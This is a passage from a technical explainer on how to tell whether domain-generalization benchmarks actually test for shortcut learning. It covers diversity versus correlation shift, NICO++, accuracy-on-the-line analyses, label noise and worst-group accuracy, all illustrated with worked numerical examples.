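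No one has an ideal core-only predictor for photographs, but an evaluator can approximate one by training a model on data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Xiao and colleagues trained such a model on pictures with random backgrounds. Its lower score on the original ImageNet pictures suggests that using backgrounds improves accuracy on them, although training on composite pictures may explain part of the difference.

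### Changes in appearance and changes in association

Researchers have tried to measure what kind of shift a dataset contains without first identifying a shortcut. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. Diversity shift comes from non-core features that occur in only one of the two environments being compared, such as pencil strokes when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. Correlation shift comes from non-core features that occur in both environments but relate differently to the label in each.

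Let z be a value of the non-core features, with probability density p(z) in training and q(z) in the test. Let S be the set of values that occur in only one environment and T the set that occurs in both. Ye and colleagues define

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

and

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either environment. The definitions assume that each label is equally frequent in training and test and that the core features determine the label by the same rule in both.

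For a yes-or-no shortcut whose two values are equally common, the correlation measure D_cor is 0.1 if the shortcut's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 80%, and 0.2 if it falls to 70%. With a core cue that is right 75% of the time, as in the first example, the shortcut model is still more accurate after the smaller shift, but not after the larger one. D_cor is also 0.1 if the agreement rises from 90% to 100%, which makes the shortcut even more useful. So a positive D_cor means that an association has changed, but the change may not expose a model that relies on it.

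To estimate the two quantities on real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which environment an image and its label came from. This encourages the network to learn features whose joint distribution with the label differs between environments. They then estimate how often each value of those features occurs in each environment, and assign it to S or T depending on whether it occurs in both.

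Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, in a modified version of CelebA and in NICO, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. On the four datasets with mostly diversity shift, ERM averaged 70.5%, and only one of 15 specialized methods had a higher average, at 71.1%. IRM averaged 70.3% and Group DRO 68.9%. Most of the methods beat ERM on only one of the two groups of datasets or on neither.

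This supports the suspicion that many familiar benchmarks don't test for shortcuts, but it doesn't establish this for any particular benchmark. A dataset with mostly diversity shift may still break one important association. In Beery and colleagues' camera images, for example, moving to new locations removed the link between particular rocks and particular species. If those rocks never appear in the test images, their absence counts as diversity shift, even though it also removes a shortcut.

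Ye and colleagues also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and suggest that it helps explain why accuracy falls on the new images. Their estimate doesn't show that a shortcut stopped working, because the network can use any difference in how images relate to labels. Differences in how carefully the collectors removed doubtful images might also contribute to the estimate.

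The choice of split matters as much as the choice of dataset. For PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, Ye and colleagues used each environment in turn as the test set and averaged the results. They kept fixed splits for the other datasets, partly because rotating the test environment would destroy the intended splits. The yes-or-no example can show why if we extend it to three equally large environments, where the shortcut agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time.

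| Training environments | Test environment | Agreement in pooled training data | Best training predictor | Core-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10% | 85% | 10% | 75% |
| 90% and 10% | 80% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% and 10% | 90% | 45% | 75% | 75% |

Only the first split reveals the shortcut. In the other two, the training data already contain the reversed association, so a model trained in the ordinary way learns to ignore the shortcut. Averaging over all three splits reduces the difference from 65 points to about 22. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026) reports the related finding that a larger shift among training environments leads to better performance.

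### Why the makers of NICO++ want the opposite

In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) instead distinguish covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, P(X), from concept shift, a change in how the whole input relates to the label, P(Y | X). They argue that a good benchmark should have a large covariate shift and a small concept shift, and they built NICO++ to have both.

NICO++ has more than 230,000 photographs of 80 categories. All the categories share ten contexts, including grass, water, sand, winter and dim light, and each category has ten more of its own. The researchers searched for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass" and kept a picture only if two annotators agreed on both its category and its context. The categories include cows and camels, so the collection has cows on sand and camels on grass, which ordinary photo collections mostly lack.

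Zhang and colleagues measure covariate shift as the largest possible change in how much two models disagree between the training and test inputs. If the models can be any functions and each error counts as 1, this equals half the total difference between the two input distributions. For concept shift, they measure how often the two environments' labelling rules disagree on the training inputs and on the test inputs, then report the smaller and the larger rate.

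| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller rate | Concept shift, larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

On these figures, PACS has a lot of concept shift, while Ye and colleagues class it as mostly diversity shift. The estimation method probably explains much of this disagreement. Nobody knows the true labelling rules, so Zhang and colleagues substitute models trained on each environment. If a model trained on photographs mistakes a sketch of a horse for a dog, the mistake adds to the estimated concept shift, even though people would label the horse the same way in both styles. The high values for PACS are therefore weak evidence that any shortcut fails there.

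Zhang and colleagues' case for a small concept shift rests on two bounds:

test error ≤ training error + covariate shift + smaller concept shift

test error ≥ larger concept shift − covariate shift − training error.

Here, error means disagreement with the environment's labelling rule. Suppose a circle belongs to class A in training and class B in the test. A model that learned the training rule perfectly would get every test circle wrong, and the training data would contain no sign of the change. Zhang and colleagues regard error from this kind of change, called concept shift, as unsolvable for algorithms, so they want a benchmark to contain little of it. Less concept shift should also make results vary less. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy was 0.82 points on PACS and 0.10 on NICO++.

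For a shortcut test, this preference can be wrong. Suppose that in the yes-or-no example, each environment's labelling rule is to pick the most likely label given both cues. When the shortcut agrees with the label more than 75% of the time in the test, both rules follow the shortcut and the concept shift is zero. When agreement falls below 75%, the test rule follows the core cue and the smaller concept shift jumps to 0.3. In this example, then, the split becomes well-specified exactly where concept shift appears.

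A core-only model can avoid the loss in this case too. The lower bound restricts models that fit the training rule closely, but a core-only model disagrees with that rule on 30% of the training inputs. At 70% agreement in the test, the larger concept shift is 0.4 and the covariate shift is 0.1, so the bound for the core-only model is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0, which equals its actual disagreement with the test rule. Learning such a model is difficult because it takes labels for the shortcut or training environments in which the shortcut's strength varies.

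A shortcut can also fail without any concept shift. If a cow's shape is clearly visible, the correct label Y given the whole picture X is the same on a beach as anywhere else. Only the link between the background and the label has changed, but a network that has seen almost no cows on beaches may still get the picture wrong. A test for the shortcut should therefore examine P(Y | Z), where Z is the suspected shortcut, rather than P(Y | X).

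In its standard form, NICO++ is a weak test of background shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues train each model on four of the common contexts and test it on two others. Every category appears in every common context, so a model gains little in training by linking a context to a category. Across six test contexts, IRM averaged 77.38% and ERM 77.36%. We would expect such similar results if backgrounds offered little to exploit, but also if IRM didn't work.

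Rearranging the same photographs can make them a better test for shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues also tried a "random" arrangement, in which each category has its own dominant contexts in training, so a context can appear with one category in training and another in the test. A "compositional" arrangement avoids this link between dominant contexts and labels.

| Arrangement | ERM | StableNet | Model trained on data from the test contexts |
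|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.2% | 77.4% | 84.6% |
| Compositional | 78.0% | 78.2% | 86.2% |

StableNet, which reweights the training examples to make features less dependent on one another, scored 3.2 points higher than ERM in the first arrangement and 0.2 points higher in the second. Nine of the ten specialized methods did better relative to ERM in the random arrangement than in the other, although several still scored below ERM. The two arrangements also differ in other ways, so the spurious links may not explain the whole difference.

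### If the right answer depends on the environment

*Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a third explanation for ERM's success. They argue that researchers have found ERM hard to beat mainly because most of the benchmarks are vision datasets with covariate shift. In PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, they write, the images change between domains but P(Y | X) stays constant. One classifier can then do well in every domain, and ERM on the pooled data can come close to it.

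This agrees with Ye and colleagues' view of PACS and Office-Home but conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' measurements. It also leaves the question about shortcuts open, as the example of the cow on the beach shows. If P(Y | X) is constant, a good common classifier exists, but a network trained on pictures of cows on grass may not find it.

Zhu and colleagues focus more on posterior drift, where P(Y | X) does change with the environment. They find it especially in language data, because people read the same sentence differently. In one dataset on attitudes to age, five annotators rated a sentence about how much "lived life" old people's appearance contains. Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative.

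Their remedy, which they call domain-informed ERM, is to give the model information M about the environment, such as an annotator's age or a reviewer's other texts, in both training and use. They prove that M never raises the lowest possible error, and they bound the reduction. It is at most the probability that the best classifier with M and the best classifier without it disagree. It is at least the average, over all cases, of the margin of the classifier with M, counted as zero where the two agree. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of that classifier's two most likely labels.

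The yes-or-no cues show how this differs from removing a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in half the environments and 10% in the other half, while the core cue still agrees 75% of the time. The shortcut is useless on the pooled data, so the best uninformed model follows the core cue and scores 75%. A model that knows the type of environment can follow the shortcut in the first half, predict the opposite in the second, and score 90%. The two models disagree in 30% of cases, with a margin of 0.5, so the bounds put the gain between 15 and 30 points, and the actual gain is 15.

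The informed model performs better because it makes better use of the shortcut, and a test that rewarded only core features would penalize it. For chest drains, M could record whether an X-ray is the patient's first or a follow-up. With that information, a model could learn how predictive a drain is in each setting, provided that its training data included enough of both and the hospital recorded the setting correctly.

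## Checking a benchmark by comparing many models

Most of the tests described so far require the evaluator to name a suspected shortcut, such as a chest drain or a grassy background. Researchers have also tried to judge a benchmark without naming one, by training many models on the same data and comparing their in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. If a shortcut helps in the training environments and hurts in the new ones, the models that rely on it most should have high ID accuracy and low OOD accuracy, so a plot of OOD against ID accuracy should slope downwards. On many benchmarks it slopes upwards instead, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Whether an upward slope suggests that the models avoid shortcuts depends partly on which models the evaluator plotted.

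### Plotting one accuracy against the other

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on samples from the training environments, varying the model type, random seed, optimizer and amount of training data. They scored every model on an in-distribution test set and an out-of-distribution test set, and plotted each model as one point.

Before plotting, they converted each accuracy to the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A straight trend between percentages has to end at 100%, but the probit scale has no upper limit. It also stretches differences near the top, so a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for slightly more than a rise from 50% to 60%.

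Miller and colleagues found much straighter trends on this scale. The model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues proposed for ImageNetV2 may explain why. In that model, the transformed accuracy on each test set is a linear function of a network's skill, so the transformed accuracies on two test sets form a straight line when plotted against each other.

Evaluators usually summarize the plot with Pearson's correlation R, which is 1 for a perfect rising line and −1 for a perfect falling one. Miller and colleagues reported R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues count any R above 0.3 as accuracy on the line and any R below −0.3 as accuracy on the inverse line. An R of 0.3 is an R² of only 0.09, while the clearest trends Miller and colleagues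 found have an R² above 0.99.

A few dozen models are not enough to measure a weak correlation. If 30 models give an R of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.60. With 1,000 models it runs from 0.24 to 0.36. Salaudeen and colleagues required enough models that one more would change the correlation by less than 1%, which took 1,010 models for VLCS and 610 for Camelyon17. But these calculations treat the models as independent draws from a population. A thousand near-copies of one network would give a precise estimate for that network but little evidence about any other.

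### The straight lines of 2021

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. The table gives some of their results.

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, new pictures collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
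| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, networks already trained on ImageNet | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

The models generally did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Using a larger network, training for longer or adding more CIFAR-10 images moved a model along the line rather than off it. Miller and colleagues concluded that improving ID performance reliably improved OOD performance on these shifts. They left open whether this was the only or the best way to improve OOD performance.

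They also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the scatter. On CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added independently to every pixel, R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, R² rose to 0.93.

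To explain the lines, Miller and colleagues analyzed a simple case. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input has d features, normally distributed around y·μ with standard deviation σ. In the new environment, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. For a linear classifier trained without any knowledge of Δ, the transformed OOD accuracy is α/γ times the transformed ID accuracy, give or take at most

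(β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d)

with probability 1 − δ. Suppose α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1. A model with 95% ID accuracy should then get about 87.5% on the new data. With 100,000 features, the deviation on the probit scale is at most 0.004 in 95% of cases. With ten features the limit is 0.43, which would allow a very untidy plot.

The result depends on the shift being unrelated to the models. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a classifier uses, so a shift along it hardly affects the predictions. When a shortcut fails, the data shift along a direction that the models do use, because using it helped them fit the training data. The theory therefore explains why many shifts produce tight lines, but it gives no reason to expect one when a shortcut fails. Miller and colleagues note that the pattern can break down if an adversary who knows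 the models chooses the shift.

### Falling lines that earlier studies missed

Wenzel and colleagues examined 172 dataset pairs and found none in which models that performed better in-distribution (ID) tended to perform worse out-of-distribution (OOD). In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued that such studies had compared too narrow a range of models.

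Their main experiment used Camelyon17. They took ten copies of a network that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for between one and ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 models trained in the ordinary way. They then repeated the retraining with 24 classifiers at a time and the loss

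L = L_classification + λ · Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ,

where the sum covers every pair of classifiers and all the training images. The gradient ∇gᵢ shows which of the network's features most affect classifier i's answer. The product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features, so the extra term pushes them to rely on different ones. This produced another 24,000 models.

Teney and colleagues plotted the models from each of the ten frozen networks separately. Among the ordinary models, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose with further training, although the differences in ID accuracy were small. The deliberately varied models covered a wider range, which made the fall clearer. Their plots also included a stretch where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, which suggests that OOD accuracy peaked and then declined as the models fitted the training hospitals more closely.

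They then removed most of that variety to see what an ordinary study would have found. When they kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and put all ten frozen networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical line, with ID accuracy nearly constant and OOD accuracy varying widely, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Mixing networks with different overall performance had hidden the trade-off within each network, and fixing the length of training had removed most of the variation that revealed it.

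Four of five other datasets showed falling patterns, to different extents. Teney and colleagues trained whole networks on all five with familiar methods, using ten seeds each, and plotted the accuracy after every pass through the data. On Waterbirds and on WildTime-arXiv, a text dataset split by date, the models with the highest ID accuracy were clearly not those with the highest OOD accuracy.

The Camelyon17 result has some weaknesses. The varied models were only linear classifiers on frozen features, and the pattern was hard to see for some of the frozen networks. Teney and colleagues didn't identify what the high-ID models were using. They show mathematically that adding a spurious feature can reduce error on the training environments and increase it elsewhere, but the slides could contain many such features.

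Four studies got different results on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend, Wenzel and colleagues a vertical line, and Teney and colleagues a falling pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues later trained 944 models and found a positive correlation on the full OOD data. The studies used different models and partly different test data, so each plot depends on those choices as well as on the dataset.

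### The case against benchmarks with a rising line

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and report that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. On this view, contrary to the usual interpretation, a rising line is evidence that the benchmark doesn't test for shortcuts.

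The argument uses a strict definition of a line. There must be a slope a and a small tolerance ε such that

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε

for every model f. Suppose first that ε is zero and the slope is positive. Every model then has the same rank on both test sets, so the model with the highest ID accuracy also has the highest OOD accuracy. A core-only model with lower ID accuracy can't overtake it there, as it would on a well-specified split.

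A small tolerance ε allows few exceptions. Let g be the gap between the transformed ID accuracies of the best training predictor and the best core-only predictor. If the core-only predictor is more accurate on the OOD data, a rising line can pass within ε of both only if ε is greater than g/2. In the earlier example with two cues of strength 1, the transformed ID accuracies are 1.41 and 1, so ε would have to exceed 0.21, a wide band compared with the tightest trends from 2021. The two properties can coexist more easily if the shortcut adds almost nothing to ID accuracy, because g is then close to zero.

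Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, while a few are well-specified. According to an article from Stanford HAI, the image datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, and the team also found that spurious correlations were a concern in the CivilComments text dataset. The article also reports their advice to favour benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to avoid averaging results across datasets, since an average can hide large differences between them.

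The later study of aggregation gives correlations for three image datasets, using the full OOD test sets:

| Dataset | OOD test data | Models trained | R | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | One camera-trap location | 2,980 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | One hospital system | 1,800 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| PACS | Sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Models fall much farther from these lines than from the ones for ImageNetV2 or CIFAR-10.2. On PACS, the line leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The strict argument applies only when every model is close to the line, so a correlation of 0.81 is weaker evidence against a benchmark than one of 0.99. Salaudeen and colleagues also found negative correlations within parts of these test sets.

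The term "misspecification" has opposite meanings in two papers. Teney and colleagues use it for a conflict between ordinary training and OOD accuracy, which produces a falling line. Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified when it lacks such a conflict. Waterbirds has this conflict, so it is misspecified in Teney and colleagues' sense, but it is the kind of data that Salaudeen and colleagues want benchmarks to contain.

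### Average or worst-group accuracy

The direction of the line can also depend on how the evaluator scores the OOD data. Suppose three models classify birds, using the bird as the core cue and the background as a shortcut. Both cues have strength 1 and independent noise with variance 1. The background matches the bird in 95% of ID and 85% of OOD test pictures, and indicates the wrong bird in the rest. The models differ only in how much weight they give the background relative to the bird.

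| Weight on background | ID average | OOD average | OOD accuracy where the background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.1% | 86.9% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% |

The three points rise when the plot shows average accuracy and fall when it shows worst-group accuracy, although the models and test pictures are the same. The background matches the label often enough in the OOD data that relying on it a little raises average accuracy, even though the models make more errors on the other pictures.

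An audit of Waterbirds or CivilComments should therefore report both plots. The evaluator needs results from many models to see whether those with higher average accuracy have higher or lower accuracy on the worst group.

### A perfect rising line with a harmful shortcut

A rising line is also possible when the shortcut lowers every model's OOD accuracy. Suppose the shortcut has strength 1 in training and −0.2 in the test, so it has become slightly misleading. Every model gives equal weight to the shortcut and the core cue. The models differ only in q, how clearly they detect the core cue, perhaps because some networks are larger or have trained for longer. With independent noise of variance 1 in each cue, a model's transformed accuracies are

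ID: (q + 1)/√2

OOD: (q − 0.2)/√2.

A core-only model with the same skill has a transformed accuracy of q in both environments.

| Core skill q | Shortcut-using model, ID | Shortcut-using model, OOD | Core-only model, ID and OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 58.4% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 96.1% | 82.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 89.8% | 97.7% |

On the probit scale, each shortcut-using model's OOD score is exactly 0.85 below its ID score, so the four models fall on a rising straight line with R = 1. Yet each would gain between 8 and 13 points on the OOD data by dropping the shortcut. The plot can't show this gain because every model in it uses the shortcut.

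Adding the four core-only models lowers R to 0.68, which still counts as accuracy on the line by the 0.3 threshold. R is about −0.9 for five models that all have q = 1 and whose weight on the shortcut rises in equal steps from zero to the weight on the core cue. The training and test environments are the same in all three cases, so R differs only because of the choice of models.

This doesn't contradict the argument of Salaudeen and colleagues, because their definition covers every possible model, including core-only ones. A line that holds for every model guarantees a high correlation in a sample with enough spread. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they give the approximate relation

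|R| ≳ 1 − ε/(|a|·σ_Y),

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of one set of transformed accuracies. But a high correlation in a sample doesn't guarantee that the line holds for models outside it. So an evaluator who finds an R of 0.95 among ordinary networks can't use the theorem alone to conclude that the benchmark is misspecified.

Real audits may well resemble the case with R = 1. Teney and colleagues warn that different architectures can share the same biases, and that even convolutional networks and vision transformers fail in similar ways. If a study uses many architectures but only ordinary training, its models could therefore differ widely in skill but only slightly in how much they rely on the shortcut.

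An evaluator can reduce this problem by adding models that should rely less on the suspected shortcut, such as networks trained on pictures with random backgrounds. In the example, the core-only model has 84.1% ID accuracy. The line through the shortcut-using models predicts 56.0% OOD accuracy for a model at that level, but the core-only model gets 84.1%, which is 28.1 points above the line.

A model can be above the line and still have lower OOD accuracy than an equally skilled model that uses the shortcut. If the shortcut had only weakened to 0.7 in the test, the line would predict 78.5% for the same core-only model, but it would score 84.1%. The shortcut-using model with equal skill would score 88.5%. The evaluator should therefore compare OOD accuracy directly between models of similar skill, as well as measuring their distance from the line.

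### Broken lines and noisy labels

A missing or falling line doesn't prove that the benchmark makes a shortcut fail. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, they didn't change which backgrounds went with which labels, but the correlation between models' accuracy on the original and noisy pictures still weakened. One possible reason, from their Gaussian analysis, is that equal noise in every direction does more damage to features that vary little than to features that vary a lot, so models that depend on different features lose different amounts of accuracy. Some of the damaged features might be shortcuts, such as fine texture, but an evaluator can't tell from the plot whether they are.

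Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data can change the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy from positive to negative. In their version of Colored MNIST, a network has to say whether a digit is below five. The colour of the digit is correlated with the label, and the researchers flipped a chosen share of the labels at random. They trained each network until it fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. With little label noise, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. With more noise, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

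They repeated this with satellite images, using a version of FMoW that links the region of the world to the type of object on the ground. They trained more than 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and regularization. In the noisy condition, the label-noise probability was 0.5.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
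| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

A network can fit a wrong label only by using details of the image unrelated to the task, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Adding training data at the same error rate makes the problem worse, because the network has more wrong labels to memorize. In their simulations, larger training sets always improved ID accuracy but reduced OOD accuracy if some labels were wrong.

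They also prove a bound for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in absolute value. A new environment shifts these features by independent random amounts with spread σ, and on average the shift pushes against the classifier's weights by at least γ. Let C be the highest score of any input classified as positive, and assume that C is at most kτγ. The chance that the shift turns such an input negative is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

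Γ = k(τγ − C/k)²/(2σ²M²).

If every weight is 0.1, γ is 0.5, and σ and C are both 1, the bound is 34% for 30 nuisance features and 99.97% for 100. Many small weights that hardly affect in-distribution accuracy can together ruin predictions in a new environment.

In this theory, a classifier can depend on nuisance features just because it memorized errors, even if those features don't predict the label. The line can therefore fall without any failed shortcut. The image experiments don't show this, because both datasets contained a spurious correlation by design. Further tests by Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation was necessary for the falling line, but the same kind of correlation didn't produce one when the labels were clean.

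An evaluator who finds a falling line should therefore check a sample of the training labels and compare networks that memorized the training set with networks that stopped training earlier. If the line falls only for the networks that memorized, label errors may be part of the cause, and the benchmark result could change after relabelling. To attribute the fall to a particular shortcut, the evaluator still has to change that shortcut in the test inputs.

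### Choosing a model by ID accuracy

Developers often train many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in 2020 that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for making this choice. Choosing by ID accuracy works well if ID and OOD accuracy rise together across all the candidates. Miller and colleagues suggested on this basis that developers could focus on a single metric, but Teney and colleagues reject this advice.

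In the example with the slightly misleading shortcut, at q = 2, the shortcut-using model has 98.3% ID accuracy and the core-only model has 97.7%. A developer choosing by ID accuracy would pick the shortcut-using model and lose about eight points on the OOD data. With 1,000 validation pictures, though, each ID accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the validation data can barely distinguish the two models.

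If the candidates all rely on the shortcut equally, ID accuracy identifies the best of them. But none of them is a core-only model, and the developer cannot tell from the rising line that such a model would do better.

Selecting models by ID accuracy also interferes with the audit. Teney and colleagues criticize a 2022 comparison of vision networks that kept only the versions with the best ID accuracy and trained them all for a fixed, large number of passes. This would have excluded any network that traded some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. They make the same objection to Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark paper that tuned its models for ID accuracy and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD results. All the models had 98–99% ID accuracy, so their points could only form a thin vertical strip on the plot.

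The audit should therefore include earlier checkpoints and rejected settings as well as the final models. It should also record which results come from the same training run, because a trade-off within each run can disappear when the runs are combined.

Predicting OOD accuracy without labels is difficult for related reasons. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms for this task and finds that they fail on datasets whose subgroups have strong spurious correlations. To check whether subgroups alone were the problem, the researchers tested five of the algorithms on each of the seven categories in PACS, which are subgroups without such correlations. The average rank correlation for a category was between 0.64 and 0.79, so the failure didn't recur. A developer who uses such a prediction in place of ID accuracy could still choose the wrong model when a strong shortcut is present.

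According to the Stanford HAI article, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend considering other criteria for selecting models when the evaluation doesn't reflect the intended use. One option is to compare models with similar in-distribution accuracy on a separate validation set where the suspected shortcut fails. A held-out training environment can serve the same purpose, but only if the shortcut behaves differently there.

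Choosing a model by its score on the OOD test set would inflate that score, because the choice would be fitted to the test data. In DomainBed, IRM scored much higher on Colored MNIST when it was tuned on the test environment, which shows how large the inflation could be. A developer who wants both to select a model and to report its robustness needs a separate set of data for each, and the shortcut must fail in both sets.

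## Finding the failures that an average score hides

Suppose a shortcut holds for 90% of the examples in an OOD test set and fails for the other 10%. Model A is right on 95% of the first part and 30% of the second. Model B is right on 85% and 80%. Their average scores are

A: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%

B: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 80% = 84.5%.

Model A wins by four points, although it is wrong on most of the examples where the shortcut fails. If those examples are a share m of the total, A's lead is 10 − 60m points, so A is ahead as long as m is less than one in six. A hospital with a share below that would choose A if it looked only at the average.

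The same averaging can hide failures in a plot of many models. Accuracy on the line can hold for a whole test set even when the models with the highest ID accuracy do worst on part of it. How an evaluator can find that part depends on what somebody has recorded about the test examples.

### When someone has recorded the shortcut

An evaluator who has recorded the shortcut's value for each example can report worst-group accuracy. When the shortcut is a chest drain, the four groups are patients with and without a collapsed lung, each with and without a drain. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used groups of this kind to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets.

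The groups that matter most are often tiny. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 of the 4,795 pictures. In CXRMultisite, a collection of chest X-rays, the smallest group has 574 of 338,134. If the CXRMultisite test set of 39,781 images has the same proportions, that group has about 68 test images, and a measured accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

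Developers make this worse when they also use a tiny group to choose a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes experiments in which the validation set had only two minority examples. Average group accuracy on the validation data greatly overestimated accuracy on the test data, probably because a long search can find a model that gets both examples right by luck. A model that is right on only 20% of the minority has a 4% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 56%.

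Worst-group accuracy can also rise while precision falls. Suppose 1,000 patients have no drain, and 50 of them have a collapsed lung. At one threshold, a model correctly flags 25 of the 50 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950. At a lower threshold, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 190. Accuracy in the worse of these two groups rises from 50% to 80%, but precision, the share of flagged patients who have a collapsed lung, falls from 57% to 17%. Yang and colleagues report a trade-off of this kind between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, so an evaluator should look at both.

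A researcher can also hold the shortcut fixed and measure how much of the model's performance remains. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied models that predict properties of a tumour's DNA from pictures of its tissue. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), so a model can predict the mutation by recognising MSI. Among patients who all have MSI, the model can't use it to tell who has the mutation.

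According to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, accuracy fell substantially within such subgroups. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four cancer types. For some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% using only tumour grade, which pathologists already assess.

### Finding pictures that are out of context

Most datasets have no labels for the shortcut, but some have other annotations from which an evaluator can derive them. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, did this with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Annotators had outlined the objects in each picture, such as cows and cars, and later the background materials, such as grass and sky. These annotations gave 171 yes-or-no tasks, such as "is there a cow in this picture?"

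For each object Y, Madras and Zemel looked for other things C that usually appear with it and take up more of the picture, since a large patch of grass is easier to detect than a distant cow. They measured this with

A(C, Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y is present],

where the area of anything absent is zero. If grass covers 40% of the average cow picture and cows cover 15%, then A is 0.25. Anything that scored above 0.05 counted as a context cue. The method paired cows with grass, cars with roads and bowls with dining tables.

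A hard positive is a picture that contains the object, but with all its context cues missing or small, such as cows standing on pavement. A hard negative lacks the object but has at least one cue that covers a large area, such as a dinner table with plates and no bowls. In the illustrations, the cutoff between small and large is 10% of the picture.

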